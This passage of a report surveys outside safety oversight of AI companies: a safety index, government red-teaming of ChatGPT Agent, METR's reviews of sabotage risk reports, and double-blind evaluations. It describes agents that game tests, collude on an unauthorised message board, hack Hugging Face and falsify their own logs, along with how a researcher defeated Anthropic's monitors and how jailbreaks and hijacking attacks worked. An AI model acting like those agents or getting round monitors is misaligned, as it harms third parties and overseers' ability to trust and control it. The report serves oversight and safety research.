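| Company | Overall grade | Average score | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability | Information sharing | Existential safety | Answered questionnaire |
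|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B | B+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | B- | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C- | B- | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D+ | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F | D | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D- | D | F | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | No |
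| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | D- | F | No |

"Existential safety" covers a company's strategy, research and internal controls for preventing catastrophe from highly advanced AI. No company got more than a D+ for it, and Meta and every company ranked below it failed.

Public evidence supports broad distinctions, such as between a company with a detailed framework and one with none, but it supports small differences less well. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud score 0.01 apart, and their order could reverse if one expert changed their mind. The grades also partly reward disclosure, so a careful but secretive company would do badly. That is reasonable if the aim is to encourage openness, but it means a low grade could reflect either poor internal practices or a lack of disclosure.

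The experts' own views matter too. Most have worked on AI safety or regulation for years. One of them, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, and two Encode staff members signed Not For Private Gain's critique of OpenAI, so the two assessments are not entirely separate. Readers can at least check the published evidence themselves, which they can't do with a confidential audit.

The institute could not answer some of the questions in its index, including which body inside Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a launch without the executives' agreement. It also concluded that reassuring statements by leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI were an unreliable guide to their companies' conduct.

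OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment in the index, with a C+, because of its broad tests and its work with outside testers. Yet some of its staff had noticed in May that agents meant to be isolated from one another were exchanging messages on an improvised board. The institute stopped collecting evidence for the index on June 3, and the public learned of the board only after the attack on Hugging Face in July.

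## How can outsiders help with safety work without seeing the company's secrets?

Besides grading a company, outsiders can contribute to its safety work, as Bostrom hoped, and they seldom need its most valuable secrets for that. For example, someone can break a safeguard without a copy of the model's weights. But to improve a safeguard or test, outsiders need to see it or a full description of it, and companies usually keep those confidential too.

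### Government red teams at OpenAI

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute, both government bodies, did this for OpenAI.

According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf, to learn how the system worked. The team later attacked the released version and found two flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. It then combined them with a hijacking attack, which plants instructions in material that the agent reads, and the combination worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have used it to control the computer the agent was working on and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the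 flaws within one business day.

The UK institute worked for longer and with deeper access. From May to August, its researchers attacked the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave them prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models, its internal policy on biological misuse and the chain of thought of the AI monitors that watch for dangerous requests. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The two teams met about once a week. The researchers would break a safeguard, OpenAI would strengthen it, and the researchers would try again.

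OpenAI received more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, it fixed settings that had let harmful inputs or outputs through without triggering moderation. It also improved its monitors by testing them against the researchers' universal jailbreaks, prompts that get past a safeguard on almost any harmful question.

The extra access saved time, since the researchers didn't have to guess how the safeguards worked. It also led them to some flaws that an ordinary criminal would have struggled to find. By the end, according to OpenAI, the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger. Developing a universal attack now took sophisticated methods and set off many warnings, which would probably get a real attacker banned.

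Nearly all the detail comes from OpenAI, which doesn't say whether it resolved every report. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the access included non-public tools and details of safeguards, but refers readers to the companies' posts for the rest. NIST (2025), published by the agency that houses CAISI, does the same.

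### METR's review of the gpt-oss tests

Outsiders can also improve a test that they couldn't easily run themselves. Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss, OpenAI ran an experiment to see how dangerous malicious users could make the model. METR improved the experiment without testing the model itself. It read a draft of OpenAI's paper, a description of the training data and transcripts from a trial run on another model, and then questioned the researchers.

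METR (2025) made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten human experts on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. Whether OpenAI rated a model "High" for biological and chemical risk could therefore depend on that one test.

METR asked OpenAI to check that ProtocolQA was reliable and to train the model on similar material before using it. OpenAI did both. It reran every model on a corrected version of the test, because the earlier version had overstated their performance, and added training examples made by having o3 insert errors into laboratory procedures.

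| What METR recommended | Number of recommendations | Adopted, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Better ways to bring out dangerous abilities | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| A precaution against misuse | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |

OpenAI counts nine adopted recommendations, while METR counts eight. The discrepancy is probably over METR's urgent request for clear criteria for a "High" rating. OpenAI's model card, the document that accompanied the release, lists those criteria as clarified, but METR considers its request only partly addressed. When METR raised it again, OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biological and chemical risk in advance, but it didn't share them or the reasoning behind them. METR therefore helped OpenAI measure the risk more accurately without learning what result OpenAI would have considered too dangerous.

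OpenAI had also kept the scope narrow. It accepted only suggestions that were relevant to catastrophic risk and feasible within 14 business days, and it didn't ask METR whether releasing the weights was wise. The model card gives reasons for rejecting some of the outside reviewers' suggestions. For example, OpenAI rejected a suggestion to drop ProtocolQA from the risk thresholds because it said this would leave a major gap. Publishing these reasons was useful because other researchers can now judge them.

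OpenAI had the right to approve METR's account of the review, and had METR remove a reference to an unpublished draft. METR says this did not change its conclusions.

### Research on data that stays hidden

Companies can support months-long safety research through fellowships, which pay outside researchers to work on a safety problem with guidance from the company's staff. Fellows who use open models don't need access to the company's secrets, but those who want to study its training data need a way to learn from the data without taking a copy.

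EleutherAI, a nonprofit that trains and studies open models, and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, demonstrated a way for an outside evaluator to query a non-public training data set without access to the model or the sensitive data. For example, a researcher might ask how many documents describe a particular virus and receive only the number.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes a project that studied how social media companies recommend posts. The project used OpenMined's software with the Christchurch Call, an international effort against terrorist content online. According to the British government's case study *OpenMined*, a company loads information about its live algorithm onto a server, and a researcher sends a question without seeing that information.

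The company still has to decide which questions to allow. A researcher who could ask unlimited narrow questions might piece together the records the company meant to hide.

### Rivals testing each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Both used ordinary developer interfaces, with some safety filters relaxed. Neither needed the other's model weights, and Anthropic couldn't read the private reasoning of OpenAI's models.

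*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Anthropic's tests, OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's models or better overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse, such as planning terrorist attacks, usually after just a simple request. OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude models were good at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to catch invented facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, which prevented many errors but made them less useful.

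The exercise probably improved the companies' tests more than their models. OpenAI said that the results on its own models largely matched its existing research priorities. Both companies reported that their next models did better on misuse and on sycophancy, which is excessive agreement with the user. But at least OpenAI was already working on both problems, so the improvement is weak evidence that the exercise helped.

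Anthropic, on the other hand, learned about a weakness in its own testing software. It had designed the software for Claude, which is almost certainly why GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6% of conversations. Outsiders who don't know a model well can easily mistake a fault in their own setup for a fault in the model.

A rival AI company has expertise and computing power that few nonprofits can match. It also has a commercial interest in the result, though publishing both sets of findings on the same day gave each company a reason to be fair. Bowman and colleagues expect such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety work because they take so much organising. They think companies can help more people by publishing their tests for anyone to run. But developers can then train on the questions.

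### Hiding the questions and the model from each other

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training data of roughly half of 31 models. Keeping a test private doesn't fully solve this, because an evaluator who sends questions through the company's interface shows them to the company and must trust it not to keep them. The evaluator could run the test on their own computers instead, but only if the company handed over the model's weights.

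A double-blind evaluation is meant to avoid both risks. Trask and colleagues explain the idea with two millionaires who want to know which is richer without revealing their bank balances. Each sends their balance to a computer that neither can look inside. The computer runs a program both have read, reports who is richer and deletes everything.

The computer in this case is a secure enclave, a protected area built into certain chips. The manufacturer gives each chip numbers that nobody else knows. The enclave encrypts everything in its memory, so even the company that runs the data centre can't read it. It also produces a signed digital fingerprint of the software it is running, which outsiders can check before they send anything.

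Testing an AI model is harder than comparing bank balances because the programs contain secrets. Google doesn't want to show an evaluator exactly how its model runs, but an evaluator can't approve a hidden program that might copy the questions and send them out. Even secret programs consist of basic operations that everyone knows, such as adding two lists of numbers. So the owner may black out the secret parts if a checking program confirms that they use only approved operations, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

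A test then runs as follows:

1. The developer gathers the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator gathers the questions and the code for the test.
2. One of them rents an enclave and starts it. That party can switch it off but has no other special power over it.
3. Each side requests the signed fingerprint and checks that it matches the software they agreed to use.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, they exchange a dummy model and dummy questions to practise on.
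5. Each side uploads its real material over an encrypted connection, with the secret parts of its code blacked out.
6. Each side reviews what it can see of the other's code. Nothing runs until both approve.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever side they chose beforehand. When it shuts down, it destroys the key to its memory.

Anthropic and the UK institute first tried the method in 2024, as a rehearsal for a confidential biosecurity test. They used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows from a set of biology questions. MINT Research's *AVERI tested Gemini on prompts Google was never allowed to see* reports that loading the material and running the test took 1 minute 11 seconds. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial protected no real secrets.

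The first tests with real secrets on both sides took place in the summer of 2026. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with questions that no model had ever processed. The questions came from the reserve of a safety test called AILuminate and covered hazards from biological weapons to self-harm. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private questions.

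AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and graded them, so they saw the answers as well as the score. An enclave could instead return only the score, but the evaluator would then have to decide every detail of the grading in advance. AVERI gave Google a confidential report and nobody published a score, so the public learned that the method works but not how safe the model is.

Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at under 5%, citing Nvidia's measurements. They give no running time or price for the 2026 test, but say the main burden was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review.

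### How much the evaluator still has to trust Google

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, state that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", but Trask and colleagues' description of the test supports a weaker claim. An enclave protects its users as long as the company running the data centre and the chip's manufacturer don't work together against them. In this test, Google owned the model and ran the data centre, so AVERI was hiding its questions from the owner of the machine.

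The chip's encryption is designed for that situation, but the test had three gaps. Some of Google's code was too hard to rewrite in approved operations, so AVERI accepted it without a full inspection. Google's own services signed and checked the enclave's fingerprint. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the operating system from its public source code to confirm the fingerprint was right. There is no sign that Google looked at the questions, but AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent.

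The test was also small. Flash-Lite was the cheapest model in a family more than a year old, and it fit on one chip. The largest models need many chips, and Trask and colleagues say their next step is to link protected chips together.

Even a perfect enclave can only test the model that the company puts into it, so without a further check, a company could submit one model for testing and sell another. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, presents a working prototype that also lets users check that the model they are talking to is a compliant one.

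### Why fixed questions are not enough

Both sides approve the code beforehand in an enclave, so an evaluator has to know roughly what to ask. CAISI's team succeeded because it changed its plan when the first two flaws looked useless. The UK institute's researchers kept asking for new configurations as they learned more. In an enclave, each new kind of experiment would need the company's approval, and an evaluator couldn't browse internal records to follow up a suspicion.

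Hiding the questions also makes the test less useful for fixing the model. OpenAI could fix its safeguards because it saw exactly how the attacks worked. A company that knows only that its model failed 3% of hidden questions learns little about what to fix. An evaluator could disclose some of the failed questions after the test and keep the rest hidden for next time.

One proposal would relax the first limit by placing a language model that both sides trust inside the enclave. The model could read confidential records and report only on agreed points, such as whether the company followed its own rules. It might judge cases nobody had foreseen, but it could also make mistakes or miss something a person would have noticed.

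### METR's rules for keeping secrets

Until something like that works, open-ended research depends on people who know a company's secrets and keep them. In February, METR (2026) published its rules for protecting such secrets. It sorts information into six levels, from public to available only to a few staff. When a developer gives METR access to an unreleased model, METR assigns the model an animal codename such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even with colleagues who know which model it is, and call the developer the "playful-panda lab". Only the researchers working on that evaluation can query the model or read its answers.

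New METR staff practise answering awkward questions in mock conversations. In its policy, METR also warns them about less obvious leaks. A meeting's title may appear on the screen outside a conference room, and a bet on a public prediction market may reveal what an employee knows. Even truthfully saying that METR has no access to a certain model helps people guess which models it can access. METR keeps a log of slips and near misses and reviews each one.

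These rules don't stop hackers, so METR also limits which devices and programs its staff can use, monitors its systems for intruders and has its security tested at least once a year. METR (2026) disclosed in August that someone had still managed to steal a key to public models in March and run up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident.

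Confidentiality also hinders safety work. When only a few people may see a model's answers, fewer colleagues can catch their mistakes. METR's staff may say publicly that a company's published safety framework lacks something they recommend. But outside official statements, they should avoid saying that no company has a model close to performing some task, because listeners might infer what they have seen in private. The people best placed to warn or reassure the public about unreleased models therefore have to be unusually careful about what they say.

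## What have outside reviewers found when companies let them in?

Much of the public record on this question comes from METR, which has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, examined the internal models of four companies and investigated the attack on Hugging Face. METR has usually agreed with the companies that the risk of catastrophe from their current models was low. But it has often thought their evidence was weaker than they did, and its questions have sometimes led a company to discover its own mistake.

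### Early tests, 2023 to 2025

METR, then called ARC Evals, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude in early 2023. METR later corrected people who took this for an audit, describing the tests as informal pilots or research collaborations that provided no meaningful oversight. It had signed non-disclosure agreements, so it had no right to share its findings with outsiders, and nobody formally expected those findings to influence the release. It couldn't fine-tune GPT-4 and never had the final version, which included improvements relevant to some of the abilities METR was testing.

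In 2024 AI Lab Watch, a blog about companies' safety practices, reported that METR seemed to have had no special access since the first half of 2023, though many people in AI safety still believed it routinely saw new models before the public did. The blog identified only one recent case of a company giving any evaluator early access to test for dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind had shared models with outside groups, apparently including the UK AI Safety Institute, but the company left the safety training in place and didn't allow fine-tuning.

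Companies invited outsiders to red-team their models, but AI Lab Watch considered this a poor substitute for testing by an evaluation team. A red-teamer might spend about ten hours looking for bad behaviour in any way they liked, whereas an evaluation team brings tests that it has spent perhaps 10,000 hours developing. Anthropic had said that working with METR required significant science and engineering support. AI Lab Watch accepted that deep access might be hard to provide, but couldn't see why letting evaluators query the models would be.

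Access then improved. METR lists evaluations done in partnership with developers, from GPT-4o in August 2024 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. When it evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, it introduced an "assurance checklist" of statements about the model that the developer must confirm or decline to confirm. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its test results weren't misleading. The answers are attestations, so their reliability depends on OpenAI's knowledge and honesty.

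### Anthropic's sabotage report of October 2025

METR next reviewed a company's whole argument about risk. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that Anthropic's models, acting on their own, would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe, and judged it very low but not fully negligible. They wrote the report as practice for duties that Anthropic's safety framework might later impose, and published it with METR's review and an internal one.

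Their case rested on three claims about Claude Opus 4:

1. It was unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those that required more than tens of minutes of independent work.
2. It couldn't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks.
3. It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next.

They then considered nine ways the model could commit sabotage, such as poisoning the training data of future models or running unauthorised copies of itself inside the company.

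METR spent about ten weeks reviewing Anthropic's report on sabotage risk. It relied mainly on documents and questions, though it also knew the models from its own earlier tests. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what Anthropic shared, including the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, samples from Anthropic's alignment tests and the evidence Anthropic had used to conclude that the model fell below one of its danger thresholds. Anthropic also let METR talk to Apollo Research about Apollo's tests of an early checkpoint.

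One item on METR's checklist concerned the chain of thought. If training penalises a model for writing down a bad plan, the model may learn to stop writing such plans without giving them up, which would falsely reassure anyone monitoring its reasoning. Anthropic first answered that training had put only negligible pressure on the chain of thought. METR asked for details, so Anthropic investigated further and found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible. It revised parts of its report and later described publicly how it had dealt with the problem in several models.

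An outsider could not have learned this by querying Claude, because it concerned how Anthropic had trained the model. Anthropic found the evidence after METR asked a precise question and then asked again. Asking was enough because Anthropic was willing to look and to report an unwelcome answer.

METR's main disagreement was on the same subject. It thought Opus 4 might pursue bad aims by something like instinct, without putting them into words, and might recognise tests the same way. Either would have made Anthropic's alignment tests less informative than the company claimed. METR still agreed that the risk was low, partly because the model's abilities were so limited, but that reason weakens as models become more capable.

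METR said it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. To look for false answers on the checklist, it asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the answers. Anthropic called for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them and other staff privately, but METR managed to interview only one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the checklist. METR had to assume good faith on many other points, and acknowledged that a company could have gamed the review if it had tried.

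Anthropic had the right to review METR's text before publication and made no changes. METR found Anthropic's redactions small, clearly marked and justified on balance, and it persuaded the company to summarise some of the redacted material on computing power. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant and 17 minor issues with the report. The final version listed three significant and nine minor issues, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them.

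### Two reviews of Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 METR began a similar review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR asked more than two dozen questions over about three weeks. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it raises two major objections.

The first was that Anthropic's alignment tests might have missed too much. They relied on artificial scenarios, and METR expected the model to recognise many of these as tests. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that the tests hadn't caught. For example, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on METR's own tasks, compared with five for the previous model, although it tested the two models with different equipment and checks. METR inferred that more serious problems might also have gone unnoticed. It was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim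 that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from such an assessment.

METR's second objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of the upper limit of the model's abilities. The company relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. At first, three said this was likely and two said it was already possible. All five changed their answers when someone at Anthropic followed up, so in the final results none of the 16 believed it could be done. METR didn't know whether the five had felt pressure to change their answers. It learned of the original answers from Anthropic's public documentation, so a careful reader could have made this criticism without inside access.

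Anthropic's private answers led METR to drop or soften several other objections, but they also revealed weaknesses. Anthropic told METR that it had used an AI system to scan its training tasks for any that rewarded seeking power, and that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks. Staff had done a basic check of those tasks and found nothing more worrying than in the rest. Anthropic also disclosed that its experiments on the model's ability to complete a suspicious side task unnoticed had methodological problems and had probably overstated that ability. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability, but slightly more worried about undetected errors elsewhere in the report.

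Anthropic revised the argument in its report during the review, and METR then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. Some of METR's recommendations would have changed Anthropic's conduct, such as extending automated monitoring of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, from 10% of its use to nearly all of it. A reviewer does much more for safety if the company adopts recommendations like this than if it only rewrites a paragraph.

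METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Nobody has that evidence before a release, when a review could still prevent harm. Anthropic also had the right to veto the whole review but didn't use it. The only redaction was a rewording to reveal less about how Anthropic had changed its training. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow redactions but no veto.

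METR's next review was harsher. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had had only the evidence in Anthropic's report. It again criticised the small survey, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. It also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up AI research, and so add to the danger, well before automating all of it. METR based its agreement on its own tests and on the lack of public reports of such automation.

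METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) took into account changes that Anthropic was expected to make, but still criticized the survey. It also noted that neither Anthropic's report nor METR's review applied to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. Someone told only that METR agreed with Anthropic would not learn that the evidence was weak or that the argument did not cover this model.

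In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". METR's criticism may have contributed, but Anthropic had also seen another six months of its models' behaviour. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters for dangerous material. The gap affected chemical and biological risks, a kind of misuse that METR's sabotage reviews didn't cover.

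The August report also covered the problem that METR's questions had uncovered a year earlier. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic disclosed that it had exposed chains of thought to pressure from grading "quite a lot". The problem had apparently continued after it was found in 2025. METR published reviews of two sections of the August report, on October 20 and November 5.

### Four companies in one exercise

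Between February 16 and March 16, 2026, METR assessed how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally, to find out whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company provided its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought. Each also gave METR confidential information about what the model could do, how staff used and monitored it, and how fast capabilities were growing.

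METR organised the evidence by means, motive and opportunity. The findings below come from its own short account, *Progress Report* (2026).

| Question | Main evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Means: what could the agents do? | Six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, and companies' accounts of how they used agents | Agents could finish some software projects that take experts days or weeks, if progress was cheap to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an adversary. |
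| Motive: would they try to do harm? | Public incidents, incidents that companies reported privately, cheating in METR's own tests, and the incentives created by training | On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the job or appear to. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios where they took egregious actions to gain long-term power. |
| Opportunity: would safeguards stop them? | Facts about the models' design, descriptions of monitoring, and an attempt by a METR researcher to defeat Anthropic's monitors | The best models needed written reasoning for hard tasks, so monitoring it was likely to work. Real monitors caught many harmful actions, but their quality varied and some had weaknesses. |

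METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. But it also concluded that they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected agents to become substantially better at this within months.

A METR researcher tested Anthropic's monitors by working inside the company for three weeks, with access to internal systems, and playing the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher defeated the existing monitors with modest effort, which nobody could have learned by testing Claude from outside. However, the researcher could plan in private, while a current model has to do much of its planning in a chain of thought that monitors can read. METR judged that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also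 covered the researcher's notes, so it thought current models would find it very hard to defeat the monitors.

METR's confidence in monitoring also depended on information that only the companies had. The companies told METR enough about their models' design to show that none could carry out a long series of reasoning steps without writing them down. They also said they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. An answer that Anthropic had given METR in 2025 about its chain-of-thought training was sincere but turned out to be doubtful, so outsiders have reason to want records as well as statements.

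Each company received a private report and approved which of its confidential facts METR could publish, but none had the right to approve the public report or its conclusions. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made only small corrections and additions in response.

METR warned that the exercise was not designed to hold companies to account. A company could withdraw without the public being told until it approved information for publication, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then left. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also avoided comparing the companies and left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that mattered little to its assessment. As a result, the public learned that the monitors varied in quality, but not which company's were worst.

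METR's summary names no change that a company made because of the exercise. The exercise's main result was a public estimate of how far internal agents could get, which nobody could have made from released models alone. METR also argued that examining a whole company at regular intervals works better than examining one model on its release day, since a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it.

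### The investigation at OpenAI

Seven weeks after METR published that estimate, some of OpenAI's agents began to organise themselves without the company's permission. On July 8, OpenAI started running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, on tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. Each agent had to break into a piece of software using one specified flaw, but the test's creators estimated that 30 to 40% of the tasks were impossible. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, came across each other and set up a message board.

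OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate, and Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at its offices over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

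The agents' reasoning suggests that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, and much less to steal the answers. Early on, they had found a way to produce the "flags", the data they had to submit as proof of a successful break-in. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags, so they could have cheated without attacking anyone. Some risked their own scores to gather information for the group, and many recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task. The forum post *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* includes an excerpt in which one agent calls the activity malicious and decides not to take part.

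Hugging Face could see from its own systems that someone had broken in and could record when it shut the intruders out. The timing in METR's transcripts matched Hugging Face's, a useful check because the two sources were separate. But only someone with OpenAI's transcripts could see why the agents had broken in or how they had divided the work.

#### What the investigators had to work with

The first visit was meant to be the only one. OpenAI gave the investigators about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of this sample, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually provided 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. The two sets overlapped, so they had about 1,300 in all. To check whether the new set was complete, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to its author. They estimated that the agents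 in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

The extra data let the investigators correct mistakes. For instance, they had thought that a recurring word in the messages referred to a phase of a shared project, but on their third visit they learned that it was part of an agent's name. Under the original two-day plan, they would have relied on a sample that OpenAI had selected and published this error with no way to notice it.

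The outside reviewers could not question the model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The reviewers spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

The transcripts were also less reliable than such records usually are, because some agents had tried to falsify their own. The investigators found small, successful experiments in falsification in about 7% of the transcripts. They found no sign of large-scale falsification, but if it had been done well enough, it would have left no sign. Outside reviewers who depend on a company's logs now have to consider whether the AI systems under investigation could have altered them.

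#### AI agents as investigators

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is roughly a word or part of one). The three investigators couldn't read them all in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were too long and obscure for the investigators to check fully.

These agents made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to take on the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. When one attacker hid a malicious change behind an innocent description, the agent that summarised the episode didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

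GPT-5.6 Sol had also made up about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. The investigators noticed no case where it lied to them about what the other agents had done, but they couldn't rule it out. They expected a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but no team of people could have got through the material in time. Comparing answers from several developers' models would make a shared bias less likely, and METR had recommended much the same to Anthropic in March for Anthropic's own important reviews.

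#### What OpenAI kept out of scope

OpenAI agreed to seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed for such investigations, and covered topics such as the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning and whether the agents had hidden what they were doing. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts came from July 7 or later. This excluded the message boards from May and the agents' continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after July 13. The investigators could explain in detail what the agents had done, but had no mandate to judge OpenAI's safeguards, its own inquiry or its plans to prevent a repeat.

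OpenAI could remove any confidential information from the published report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from chains of thought, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators paraphrased some of the rest, and said the report disclosed every redaction important to their conclusions. They also changed the emphasis and tone in places after comments from OpenAI. They stood by their findings, but admitted that they worried a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced their judgment calls.

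Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI released its own 37-page account on the same day as the independent investigators' 91-page report. OpenAI's account drew partly on the investigators' work but also covered events before and after the attack that they had not examined. The investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's account and had no mandate to confirm it, but readers could easily assume that they had vouched for all of it.

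A commenter on the forum post accused OpenAI of imposing extremely restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. This criticism is fair about the scope of the investigation but less fair about the evidence within it, since OpenAI shared far more data than it first offered and let outsiders in while its own inquiry was still going on.

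The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with the ability to run the models involved and analyse their training data. At OpenAI, by contrast, the investigators could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the main model behind the attack. The agreed questions also left out those most useful for preventing another attack: how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a broader pattern and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

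The attack also clarified METR's May estimate. The agents organised on a large scale for days, and Fortune reports that OpenAI didn't know they were hacking Hugging Face. This wasn't quite a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had started the agents itself. The attack also didn't refute METR's claim that agents couldn't hide a large operation, because that claim applied only to a company that was actively investigating.

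### Later exercises

METR lists a second risk assessment exercise for August to October 2026 but gives no findings. In late October, its list of assessments included no assessments of incidents at Anthropic. OpenAI's pilots of embedded evaluation had only just begun in November.

METR has proposed a standard set of subjects for outside reviews: a developer's internal incidents, whether its agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up its research. When studying the incidents, METR would also ask whether training might be suppressing evidence of worse behaviour. Anthropic first answered a similar question wrongly in 2025.

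## What do evaluators working inside AI companies get to see?

The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack had to ask OpenAI for every batch of transcripts, and they needed two more visits because the first batch was too narrow. Someone already working there with an employee's access could have searched for the rest. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators that kind of access, but OpenAI's first contracts, signed two months later, provide much less.

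### From the September pledges to the November contracts

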